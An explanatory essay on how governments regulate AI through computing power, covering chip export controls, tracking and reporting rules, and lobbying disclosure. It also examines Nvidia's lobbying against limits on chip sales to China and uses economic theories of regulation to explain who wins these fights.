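# Industry lobbying and the politics of rules on AI computing power

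## What are compute rules, and who has a stake in them?

Compute rules are the laws, regulations and licence conditions that governments use to try to steer artificial intelligence by regulating the computing power, or "compute", it needs. They may determine who can buy an advanced chip, who has to tell the government about a large data centre, or how big a training run can get before its developer takes on legal duties.

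*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument for regulating AI through hardware. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to share, whereas chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold, and few companies can make them. Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI at the time, and almost everyone else with detailed knowledge of compute also has some stake in the rules about it.

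### Chips and FLOP

AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, are processors built to do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. AI companies use them for training, which means producing a model by running vast amounts of data through it, and for inference, which means running the finished model for users.

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a decimal number. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or cluster. Rules about models are usually based on total FLOP, and rules about chip exports are based on speed, among other things.

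President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, has a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Real training runs lose much of that while chips wait for data and for each other. At 40 per cent of that maximum, or 4 × 10^19 operations per second, the cluster would reach the threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

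### From chip design to AI lab

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of these chips but do not manufacture them. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea make most of them, using machines from firms such as ASML in the Netherlands and Applied Materials in the United States. The research group Epoch AI explains that a frontier chip also needs stacks of fast memory and specialised packaging to join the memory to the processor. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory. Server makers such as Dell and Super Micro then build the chips into racks, some of which reach their final owner through distributors and small resellers. The supply chain narrows from AI models back to chipmaking machinery. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this narrowing layer by layer.

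Most of the chips end up in data centres. The largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are known as hyperscalers and rent computing capacity to others. AI labs train the models. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, note that OpenAI and Anthropic have met their computing needs mainly by buying cloud services, and that the groups overlap a good deal. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023. Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic. Google also designs chips and trains its own models, so a single rule can help one part of the company and hurt another. Claims about what "the AI industry" wants from a compute rule should therefore specify which part of the industry they mean.

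### Five kinds of rule

An export control requires a seller to obtain a government licence before sending a good or technology abroad, or forbids the sale. For AI chips, much depends on how officials review licence applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse by default, which some lawyers regard as effectively a ban. Under "case-by-case review", a sale can go ahead if the exporter meets the conditions. In January 2026 the United States moved the H200, the MI325X and similar chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Tight controls reduce sales for chip designers and equipment makers. They may help American AI developers by limiting the hardware available to Chinese competitors. They may also help Chinese chipmakers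 such as Huawei by reducing foreign competition in China, which is the main argument that opponents of the controls make.

Chip tracking covers what happens to chips after they are sold. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe methods that range from inspectors reading serial numbers to timing how long a chip takes to answer trusted servers. A signal covers roughly 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if it travels there and back within ten milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Exporters and data-centre operators would bear much of the cost, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, lacks the staff and technology to do it all. Sellers also have a legal reason to be wary. At present Nvidia and the server makers are not liable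 for what a reseller does with their chips unless they have "knowledge" of a planned diversion, and tracking data could give them that knowledge. But officials might be readier to approve exports by a seller that can prove where its chips are, and auditing firms would gain business.

Reporting rules require companies to tell the government about things it cannot easily see, such as a planned training run or a large new cluster. Know-your-customer rules, borrowed from banking, require cloud providers to establish who is renting their machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the customer's real owners, key personnel and stated purpose among the things to check, but acknowledges that if one provider turns a customer away, the customer can spread the work over several others. Cloud companies do the paperwork and risk losing foreign customers, while customers give up some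 privacy. Regulators learn who uses large amounts of compute. Large providers may also gain a little, because they can spread the cost of a compliance department over more business than a small competitor can.

Sources disagree about how far American export controls already cover cloud computing. The American Action Forum, a think tank, describes them as covering remote computing services, while Avellar and Grunewald treat the regulation of cloud access as a future possibility. The disagreement is probably due in part to a BIS policy statement, discussed in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, that restricts some activities connected with AI training in particular countries. The statement affects some cloud business but does not require a licence for every rental.

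A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Biden's order set thresholds of 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers of models above these thresholds had to notify the government and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations. Only the few companies that train the largest models bear the burden, which presumably makes thresholds easier to pass than rules that bind the whole sector. The standard objection is that compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and that the right threshold changes as algorithms and hardware improve.

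Licensing and caps are the strictest compute rules. A licensing rule would require developers to get permission before using a large amount of compute, and a cap would limit how much anyone could use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud providers refuse compute above a set level to unverified users. Sastry and colleagues discuss physical limits on how many chips can be networked together. These rules would burden frontier developers first, and then the chipmakers and cloud companies that sell to them. A company that already holds a licence could benefit, and critics of licensing have warned for years that incumbents would capture the regulator.

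### Who makes the rules in Washington

The US Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and Congress has handed much of it to the president. The main statute governing chip exports is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers it, writes the detailed regulations and keeps the list of controlled items.

*The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) describes how several departments handle individual licences. Commerce receives the application, and State, Defense and Energy may review it and have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If they disagree, the dispute goes through three levels of committee, and a cabinet member who disagrees with the decision at the highest level can appeal to the president. An exporter can appeal a refusal by showing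 that buyers can readily get a comparable product from a non-American source. This gives exporters a formal way to raise the common complaint that a ban merely hands the sale to a foreign competitor.

The executive branch can change policy quickly and without a vote. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25 per cent payment. By mid-January a presidential proclamation had imposed a matching tariff on such chips entering the United States, and a BIS rule had created a way to export them, provided they were first tested in a US laboratory. The Congressional Research Service questioned the legality of parts of this arrangement because the 2018 act forbids fees "in connection with" export licences. It also noted that the chip companies have little reason to sue, because they might lose the licences if they won. Congress is therefore the most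 likely check on the policy.

Members of Congress can write chip limits into law through an ordinary bill, which starts in a committee such as House Foreign Affairs or Senate Banking. The bill must pass both chambers and either get the president's signature or survive a veto. Sponsors who doubt their bill can become law on its own often try to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill.

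### The late chance in the defence bill

Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than six decades. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) calls it one of the few "must-pass" bills, and members use it for matters well beyond the armed forces. A measure that would never get its own floor vote in the Senate can pass as part of it.

A provision in the annual defense bill can be dropped before the bill becomes law. The Senate Armed Services Committee does most of its drafting behind closed doors. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes a formal process in which each chamber passes its own version and a joint conference committee settles the differences. But the chambers set up no conference committee for the fiscal 2022, 2023, 2025 or 2026 bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. For fiscal 2026,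 the leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated the final text themselves. The Senate had passed its version by 77 votes to 20 on 9 October 2025, and the leaders released the agreed text on 8 December.

Those two months are useful to lobbyists. A provision that only one chamber has passed needs the other chamber's consent to survive, so its opponents can win by persuading a few negotiators to leave it out, without anyone having to cast a recorded vote against it. Once the text is public, a member who wanted the provision must either accept its loss or vote against the whole defence bill, and few will oppose the bill over a clause about chips.

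*Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act, a chip bill that had cleared the Senate, from the fiscal 2026 text after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. Because both wanted the same result, it is hard to tell what Nvidia could have done alone. Late negotiations don't always favour industry. Shortly before the fiscal 2026 bill passed, negotiators also dropped a measure to override state AI laws, even though the White House and several large technology companies wanted it.

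The fiscal 2027 bill had reached a similar point by mid-October 2026, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version the full House had passed with the Senate committee's version. A few days earlier, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business association, had sent its views to the chairman and senior minority member of each armed services committee in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

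### Channels of influence and what the public can see

Few forms of lobbying are as visible as a letter like that. Companies also use other methods, each of which leaves different evidence. They hire registered lobbyists, work through trade associations such as the Semiconductor Industry Association, comment on draft rules, talk directly to officials, pay for research and spend money on elections.

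Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, lobbying firms and companies with their own lobbyists file quarterly reports. These list a total sum, the subjects and often the bill numbers, and the chambers and agencies that the lobbyists contacted. They do not name the officials, and filers need not state which side the company took. A report can show that a chipmaker lobbied the Senate on a particular bill without showing whether it wanted to defeat the bill or amend it. The total covers everything from taxes to factory subsidies, so it does not show what a company spent on export controls. The law counts a person as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their working time for a client, so a chief executive who calls the president a few times a year does not have to register. Trade associations file under their own names, which tends to hide disagreements among their members.

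Comments on draft rules are the best evidence of what a company asked for, because they are usually signed, public and argued in detail. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the ordinary duty to consult before it issues a rule. BIS sometimes invites comments anyway, occasionally after the rule is already in force. When it doesn't, private conversations with officials matter more, and there is less of a record of what companies requested.

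Money for research and elections is even harder to trace. American think tanks have no general duty to publish their donors, though some do. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. They must name their donors, but a donor can be a non-profit that keeps its own donors secret. The lobbying law largely does not cover campaigns aimed at the public. Khawam describes about a dozen conservative influencers attacking a chip bill within two days in January 2026, using strikingly similar words and, in two cases, the same typo. Nobody has established who, if anyone, paid them.

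EU disclosure rules reveal more than American ones about lobbyists' meetings, but less about their spending. Companies that want to meet a European commissioner have to sign up to the Transparency Register, where they name the EU proposals they follow and report their own yearly lobbying costs, in broad bands and for all subjects together. The Commission publishes the meetings that commissioners and senior officials hold with lobbyists, and members of the European Parliament have to publish theirs, so an outsider can often work out who met whom about the AI Act, which American filings do not allow. The larger gap is in lobbying of national governments, which negotiate EU laws alongside the Parliament. A company that lobbies a ministry in Paris or Berlin is subject to French or German disclosure rules.

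## Why does a concentrated chip industry both help regulators and resist them?

So few firms make advanced AI chips that a government can regulate the whole trade by dealing with a handful of companies. But so few firms can also easily agree on a lobbying position, and the largest have so much at stake that they would fund the lobbying alone if they had to.

ASML is the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on leading chips. TSMC earned about 70 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in mid-2025, according to the market researcher TrendForce. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the stacked memory. In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips supplied more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Google's and Amazon's own chips supplied much of the rest.

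In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit under earlier limits on sales to China. Officials had to notify only one company to impose the requirement. Nvidia (2026) reported in a quarterly filing that the requirement led to a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. By August the government was granting licences for the chip.

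### Four theories and their predictions

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often beat large ones. If a policy is worth V to a group and one member would receive a fraction F of that, the member will pay for the entire campaign alone if F × V exceeds the campaign's cost. For example, if a rule change is worth $10 billion to the chip industry and one firm stands to get half, that firm will fund a $10 million campaign even if its competitors contribute nothing. If the same $10 billion were spread over 340 million Americans, each would get about $29, which is too little to make lobbying worth their time.

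Olson's theory implies that a rule will face well-funded opposition and weak support if it imposes large costs on a few chip sellers and spreads a security benefit across the whole public. The weakness of this prediction is that a committee chair or a Pentagon official can push for chip controls on the public's behalf, without waiting for millions of citizens to organise.

George Stigler went further in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries often want regulation because the state can give them subsidies, keep out new competitors and hold back substitutes. One of his tests compared the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the 1930s. Limits tended to be looser where farmers owned more lorries, and where railways carried goods over longer distances and so faced less competition from lorries. For compute, Stigler's theory predicts that large firms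 will favour licences and paperwork that smaller competitors cannot afford, and that rules which start out hostile to an industry will drift towards its interests. The theory fits proposals to license AI developers better than it fits chip export controls, which Nvidia clearly did not seek.

Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory (1983) describes coalitions between moral and commercial supporters of the same rule. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, which gave politicians a respectable argument for the bans. Bootleggers wanted to keep the bans because they shut down legal competition for a day. For compute rules, the Baptists are the people worried about China's military or about dangerous AI, and the possible bootleggers include American AI labs with Chinese competitors and firms that would sell compliance services. The theory predicts that a rule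 with both kinds of backer has the best chance of succeeding, and that its details will suit the commercial backers. A cap on training compute should struggle because it has plenty of Baptists but few obvious bootleggers. The theory is easy to abuse because almost every rule benefits some company. Finding a beneficiary afterwards proves little unless that company also pushed for the rule.

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global economic networks tend to run through a few hubs, and that a state with legal power over a hub can use it in two ways. It can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. They cite SWIFT, the financial messaging system, as an example of both. American officials used its data to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 it disconnected Iranian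 banks under American and European pressure.

Export controls on chips are chokepoint rules, while chip tracking and know-your-customer rules are closer to the panopticon. The theory predicts that governments will target the narrowest layer of the supply chain their law can reach, and press allies to act where it doesn't reach far enough, as Washington did when it pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's best machines out of China. It also implies that every cut-off gives its target a reason to build a way around the hub. Nvidia makes this argument to investors, saying that its exclusion from China's data-centre market has helped competitors build larger communities of developers and customers. Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying this, but the mechanism is plausible, and the main disagreement is about how quickly it works.

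Olson's theory does not easily explain how the restrictions began. In August 2022 the US government imposed licence requirements on sales to China of Nvidia's two best AI chips, the A100 and H100. Nvidia had more to lose from the requirements than anyone else, but it did not prevent them. This may be partly because it had hardly any organisation in Washington at the time.

### Nvidia's arrival in Washington

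Nvidia returned to federal lobbying in December 2022, a few months after those first restrictions, according to disclosure filings analyzed in *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Its lobbying stayed small for two years. In early 2024 it paid two outside firms $80,000 each per quarter, and in the first quarter of 2025 its spending jumped to nearly $1 million, as Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* reported. Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, recorded Nvidia's highest quarterly spending of that year, and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) gives a more recent quarterly figure.

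| Period | Nvidia's disclosed federal lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to end of 2023 | about $0.6 million | calculated from Issue One |
| 2024 | $0.64 million | Issue One |
| First quarter of 2025 | nearly $1 million | Wccftech |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.9 million | Legis1 |
| All of 2025 | $4.95 million | Issue One |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $1.25 million | The Next Web |

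A figure of about $3.5 million for 2025 also circulates, but it appears to cover only the first nine months.

The money paid for a larger government relations team and more outside help. U.S. Senate disclosure records list two outside lobbying engagements for Nvidia that took effect in August 2025, one of which covers defence issues. According to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of corporate influence, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, kept away from Washington until Donald Trump won the 2024 election, then aligned himself and the company with the new administration's AI policies. In August 2026 Nvidia formed a federal political action committee (Lee, 2026, *Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying*). Unlike a super PAC, it can give money directly to candidates, within legal limits.

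Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over as interim chief executive, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). It's too early to tell how much of Nvidia's access to the White House depended on Huang himself.

### The stake and the spending

In May 2025 Nvidia told investors that the new licence requirement would cost it about $8 billion in H20 sales in the following quarter. At that rate it would lose $32 billion in sales a year, roughly 6,500 times the $4.95 million it disclosed spending on lobbying in 2025.

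That is a crude estimate and probably too high, partly because it counts sales rather than profit. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report, gives an operating margin of about 60 per cent for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. At that margin, $32 billion of sales would produce about $19 billion of operating profit. Nvidia has also been short of supply, so it could presumably have sold some of the lost output, or used the same factory capacity, elsewhere. Its total revenue rose by 65 per cent that year, to $215.9 billion. Customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong still accounted for $19.7 billion of that revenue, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). But even counting only Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge, the stake was about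 900 times the lobbying spending.

On the $19 billion estimate, spending $4.95 million makes sense if it raises the chance of recovering one year's profit by about one in 4,000. Suppose, generously to Olson's critics, that selling these chips to China would do $32 billion of damage a year to American security, shared equally. Each American's share is about $94. For an ordinary opponent of the sales who values an hour at $30, spending that hour writing to Congress would make sense only if they believed the letter had almost a one-in-three chance of deciding the matter. People do write such letters because they care about more than their own $94, and they roughly correspond to Yandle's Baptists.

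### Tullock's puzzle

Given these numbers, it makes sense that Nvidia lobbies and the average citizen doesn't. But Nvidia's spending looks strangely small by comparison. Its disclosed lobbying in 2025 came to about $23 for every million dollars of revenue. If $5 million has even a slight chance of saving the company billions, it isn't obvious why Nvidia doesn't spend $500 million.

Writing about American politics in general, the economist Gordon Tullock asked in *The Purchase of Politicians* (1972) why firms spent so little to get government favours worth enormous sums.

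Some of the gap between lobbying spending and lost sales comes from how the spending is counted. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported in December 2026 that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had helped direct a campaign worth nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's sales to China. Part of it ran through the Semiconductor Industry Association, where Teter was a longtime board member. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, could not find the source of $3.7 million of that total in the filings. A shareholder resolution published by ICCR, a coalition of investors, calls for Nvidia to disclose more about its lobbying and notes that Intel and Qualcomm already report how much of their dues trade associations spend on lobbying. But better accounting can't explain the whole gap, because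 even at $10.5 million, the estimated lost sales would be about 3,000 times the spending.

A better reply is that the comparison wrongly sets everything at stake against the whole budget, when a company actually decides whether the next million dollars will change anything. Once every relevant official has heard Nvidia's case, more lobbyists may add almost nothing. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, gives a related answer, arguing that campaign donations have little effect on how legislators vote and that most donors give as a form of participation, much as they might support a charity. However, that answer is about donations, and large companies usually spend more on lobbying.

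A lobbying victory may also be worth less than it appears. After the US government granted licences for the H20 in August 2025, Nvidia earned only about $60 million from sales under them, because the Chinese government restricted purchases. That is about 12 times Nvidia's disclosed lobbying spending for the year, far less than 6,500 times. The H200 followed the same pattern, with shipments to China making up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue by the quarter that ended in July 2026. A firm that needs the consent of two governments should spend less on persuading one of them than the headline stake suggests.

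Tullock wondered why politicians sold valuable favours so cheaply, but in this case the president asked for a share of Nvidia's H200 sales, which no lobbying report records. Nvidia says it has been unable to pass on any of the 25 per cent H200 tariff to its customers. On $32 billion of sales, a charge at that rate would be about $8 billion, or some 1,600 times the company's disclosed lobbying spending in 2025.

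### Customers and rivals

Olson's argument works best when one side is concentrated and the other is scattered, but Nvidia's buyers are concentrated too. Hyperscalers supplied $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing. Three direct customers accounted for 44 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue in the first half of its fiscal year, though direct customers can include server makers and distributors as well as cloud companies.

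These buyers are at least as well organised in Washington. By Issue One's count, Meta spent $26.3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, Alphabet $16.6 million and Microsoft $10.1 million, together more than ten times what Nvidia spent. Amazon spent $4.4 million in the third quarter alone (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025). Most of that money had little to do with chips, since these companies also lobby on privacy, digital taxes and online safety, but they already have the staff and contacts to fight over a chip rule. AI labs are catching up. Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, more than Nvidia did.

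Cloud companies and AI labs can have different interests from Nvidia's when chips are scarce, because a chip sold to China may be one that an American customer has to wait for. So they backed the GAIN AI Act, while Nvidia fought it. With powerful firms on both sides, Olson's theory no longer predicts who will win. Yandle's becomes more useful, because security advocates who could never match Nvidia's resources may find a richer ally. They won't find one for a rule that costs Nvidia money if no other company profits from it.

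Nvidia also has financial ties to some of these potential opponents. By July 2026 it held equity investments worth $99 billion, and in August it agreed to guarantee leases on an Ohio data-centre campus that will house its hardware for OpenAI, capping its liability at $105 billion. If a chip rule hurt both Nvidia and OpenAI's Chinese competitors, OpenAI would have to weigh its advantage over those competitors against the financial health of the company guaranteeing its leases.

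## How did chipmakers fight limits on sales to China, and what did they win?

Chipmakers lost the fights over the export controls of 2022 and 2023 and won most of the fights of 2025. While Joe Biden was president, Nvidia responded to each new limit mainly by designing a chip that fell just below it. After Donald Trump took office, the government dropped a worldwide licensing rule, reversed its ban on the H20 and agreed to let Chinese companies apply for the much more powerful H200. In 2026 it began tightening the controls again.

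### Designing chips below the limit

In October 2022 BIS turned the letters it had sent to Nvidia and AMD that August into a general rule. The rule covered a chip only if it crossed two limits, one on processing power and one on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. To measure processing power, BIS multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. It now calls the result total processing performance, or TPP. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the limit was 4,800. The limit on data exchange was 600 gigabytes per second.

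Nvidia made the A800 and H800 by slowing the links between chips on the A100 and H100, without changing the processors. Slow links matter most when thousands of chips train one model together, and good engineers can work around part of the loss. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

In July 2023 the heads of Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm went to Washington to argue against further limits, and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) publicly asked the administration to hold off. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went ahead in October anyway. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the 2022 rule, dropping its test of link speed and adding one for performance per square millimetre of chip.

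Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance but faster memory. It was weak for training but fairly good for inference, which depends on memory speed because a model repeatedly reads its parameters from memory as it generates text. Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned in December 2023 that she would control redesigned chips of this kind "the very next day", but the H20 stayed legal to sell to China for another 16 months. The table rounds Nvidia's published specifications.

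| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2.0 | Licence needed from August 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | 2.0 | Free until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.4 | Licence needed from August 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.4 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 | 4.0 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |

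### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced chips to almost any country, not just China. It divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, and countries under US arms embargoes could buy practically nothing. Most other countries faced a national cap of roughly 50,000 H100s up to 2027, although buyers that met security standards could get more. American cloud companies could build abroad under a general authorisation if they kept at least half their computing power at home and put no more than 7 per cent in any one country in the middle group. The rule also controlled the weights of closed AI models (the numbers that make up a trained model) and gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls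 on advanced semiconductors*.

Nvidia attacked the rule on the day it came out, saying that officials had drafted it in secret and that it would weaken American leadership. The SIA objected to the lack of consultation and to the timing, days before a change of president. Oracle's Ken Glueck had already written that the rule would be among the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry and would hand much of the world market to Chinese competitors. Oracle was planning a large investment in Malaysia, which was in the capped group.

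Microsoft first said that it could comply. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to remove the caps on the middle group but keep the security standards. Microsoft could meet those standards more easily than a small cloud company, so Stigler's theory fits its position better than Nvidia's.

Anthropic was the rule's most prominent corporate supporter. In April 2025 it endorsed the rule on security grounds and asked the government to let buyers in middle-group countries get fewer chips without a licence. In response, Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling tall tales about chip smuggling.

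On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, and Nvidia announced a sale of 18,000 of its newest chips to a Saudi state-backed company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes part of the opposition to the rule to US partners and allies. Several of those governments were promising Trump investment at the time, so it is hard to credit the decision to the chipmakers alone.

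### The H20 ban and the 15 per cent deal

The April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 illustrates how little a meeting with the president can guarantee. Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club early that month. On 9 April NPR reported, citing unnamed people, that after the dinner the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the chip. The government told Nvidia about the requirement the same day. Nvidia warned investors to expect a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but the final figure was lower because the company could reuse some materials.

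Huang met Trump at the White House in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant H20 licences. Officials linked the reversal to trade talks in which the United States wanted Chinese rare-earth magnets. Huang's argument may have persuaded Trump, the H20 may have been a convenient concession, or both.

The licences did not arrive until August, after another visit by Huang. In return, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China. Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent and that Huang had bargained him down. The administration never published a rule for the arrangement, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia sold only about $60 million of H20s under the licences, so a 15 per cent share would be about $9 million.

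### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

Nvidia also wanted to sell China a version of Blackwell, its newer generation of chips. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed officials, reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and others had talked Trump out of raising the idea with Xi Jinping. Huang saw Trump again on 3 December. Five days later Trump announced that China could buy the H200, which has six to seven times the H20's processing performance. Khawam calls the shift a break with the long-standing American position that security controls are not negotiable.

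The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if they were already on sale in the United States. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the exports will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips meant for American customers. It must also confirm that the buyer is not military, describe how the buyer checks its own customers, and list any remote users from China and seven other countries. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment.

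BIS expected about 100 extra applications a year and estimated that they would add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes each. That estimate seems low for a form with nine certifications.

The rule also limits volume. A company's exports of a chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the chip's launch. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China. The allowance grows with every domestic sale and never resets. Khawam reports that the rule would let China acquire nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. If a company could connect all 900,000 in one cluster and run it at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, the cluster could do 10^26 operations,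 the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order, in a little over three days.

The 25 per cent payment is an import tariff, separate from the BIS rule. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia could otherwise ship it directly to China. But case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, so the chips have to enter the country and incur the tariff before they go to the laboratory and then to China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the tariff exempts chips imported to support the domestic technology supply chain. An import tariff also avoids, at least formally, the constitutional ban on export taxes.

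Critics doubted the safeguards would work. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued that buyers could redirect the chips once inside China, and that the most likely buyers had documented links to the Chinese military. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Congress that Nvidia "must live with" the conditions. But The Information, citing three unnamed people, reported in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

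### The case for selling

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, defended the H200 decision with much the same argument that Nvidia had used for years. The argument has three premises, some stronger than others.

*Sales keep China dependent on American chips.* Developers write AI software for particular hardware, mostly using Nvidia's CUDA tools, and switching is expensive. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Sacks argues that the United States keeps its leverage if Chinese AI runs on American chips.

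The main objection is that leverage only works if Washington might cut off supply, and Chinese buyers saw it do that with the H20. A sensible buyer would use American chips while they are available and pay for a domestic replacement at the same time, which is roughly how a leading figure in China's chip industry described the purpose of importing them. Chips already bought also keep working for years after a cut-off. Dependence on CUDA slows a country's move away from American chips more than it prevents it.

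The argument that revenue from China pays for American research is weak for Nvidia. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia spent $12.9 billion on research and development, still made a net profit of $72.9 billion, and used $33.7 billion to buy back its own shares. A shortage of cash evidently did not limit its research. When its chips are scarce, Nvidia can also sell many of them outside China. The argument is more persuasive for equipment makers such as Applied Materials, which got more than a third of its sales from China in fiscal 2024 and had fewer other customers.

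*Bans speed up Huawei.* If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, Huawei gains customers, money and developers who improve its software. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Supporters of the controls reply that China was already spending heavily on self-sufficiency before 2022, and that Huawei's problem is making enough chips, because controls on chipmaking equipment limit what Chinese factories can produce.

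The argument that selling chips to China would hold Huawei back by taking its customers depends on whether demand or factory capacity limits Huawei's output. Khawam's comparison implies that China would make about 450,000 H200-equivalents in 2026. If factory capacity is the limit, importing another 900,000 would triple the supply. Even if the imports replaced all of Huawei's production, China would have twice as many chips that year as it would without them. The argument therefore can't justify large sales by their effect over the next year or two. It is much stronger over a decade, because a company that loses its customers now may never build better factories.

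Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that no policy of selling AI chips to China can be permissive, enforceable and safe at once, and that the United States should stop selling them altogether. The industry's premises also set no clear limit on sales, because if China's dependence on American chips is good, that would seem to favour selling Blackwell chips too.

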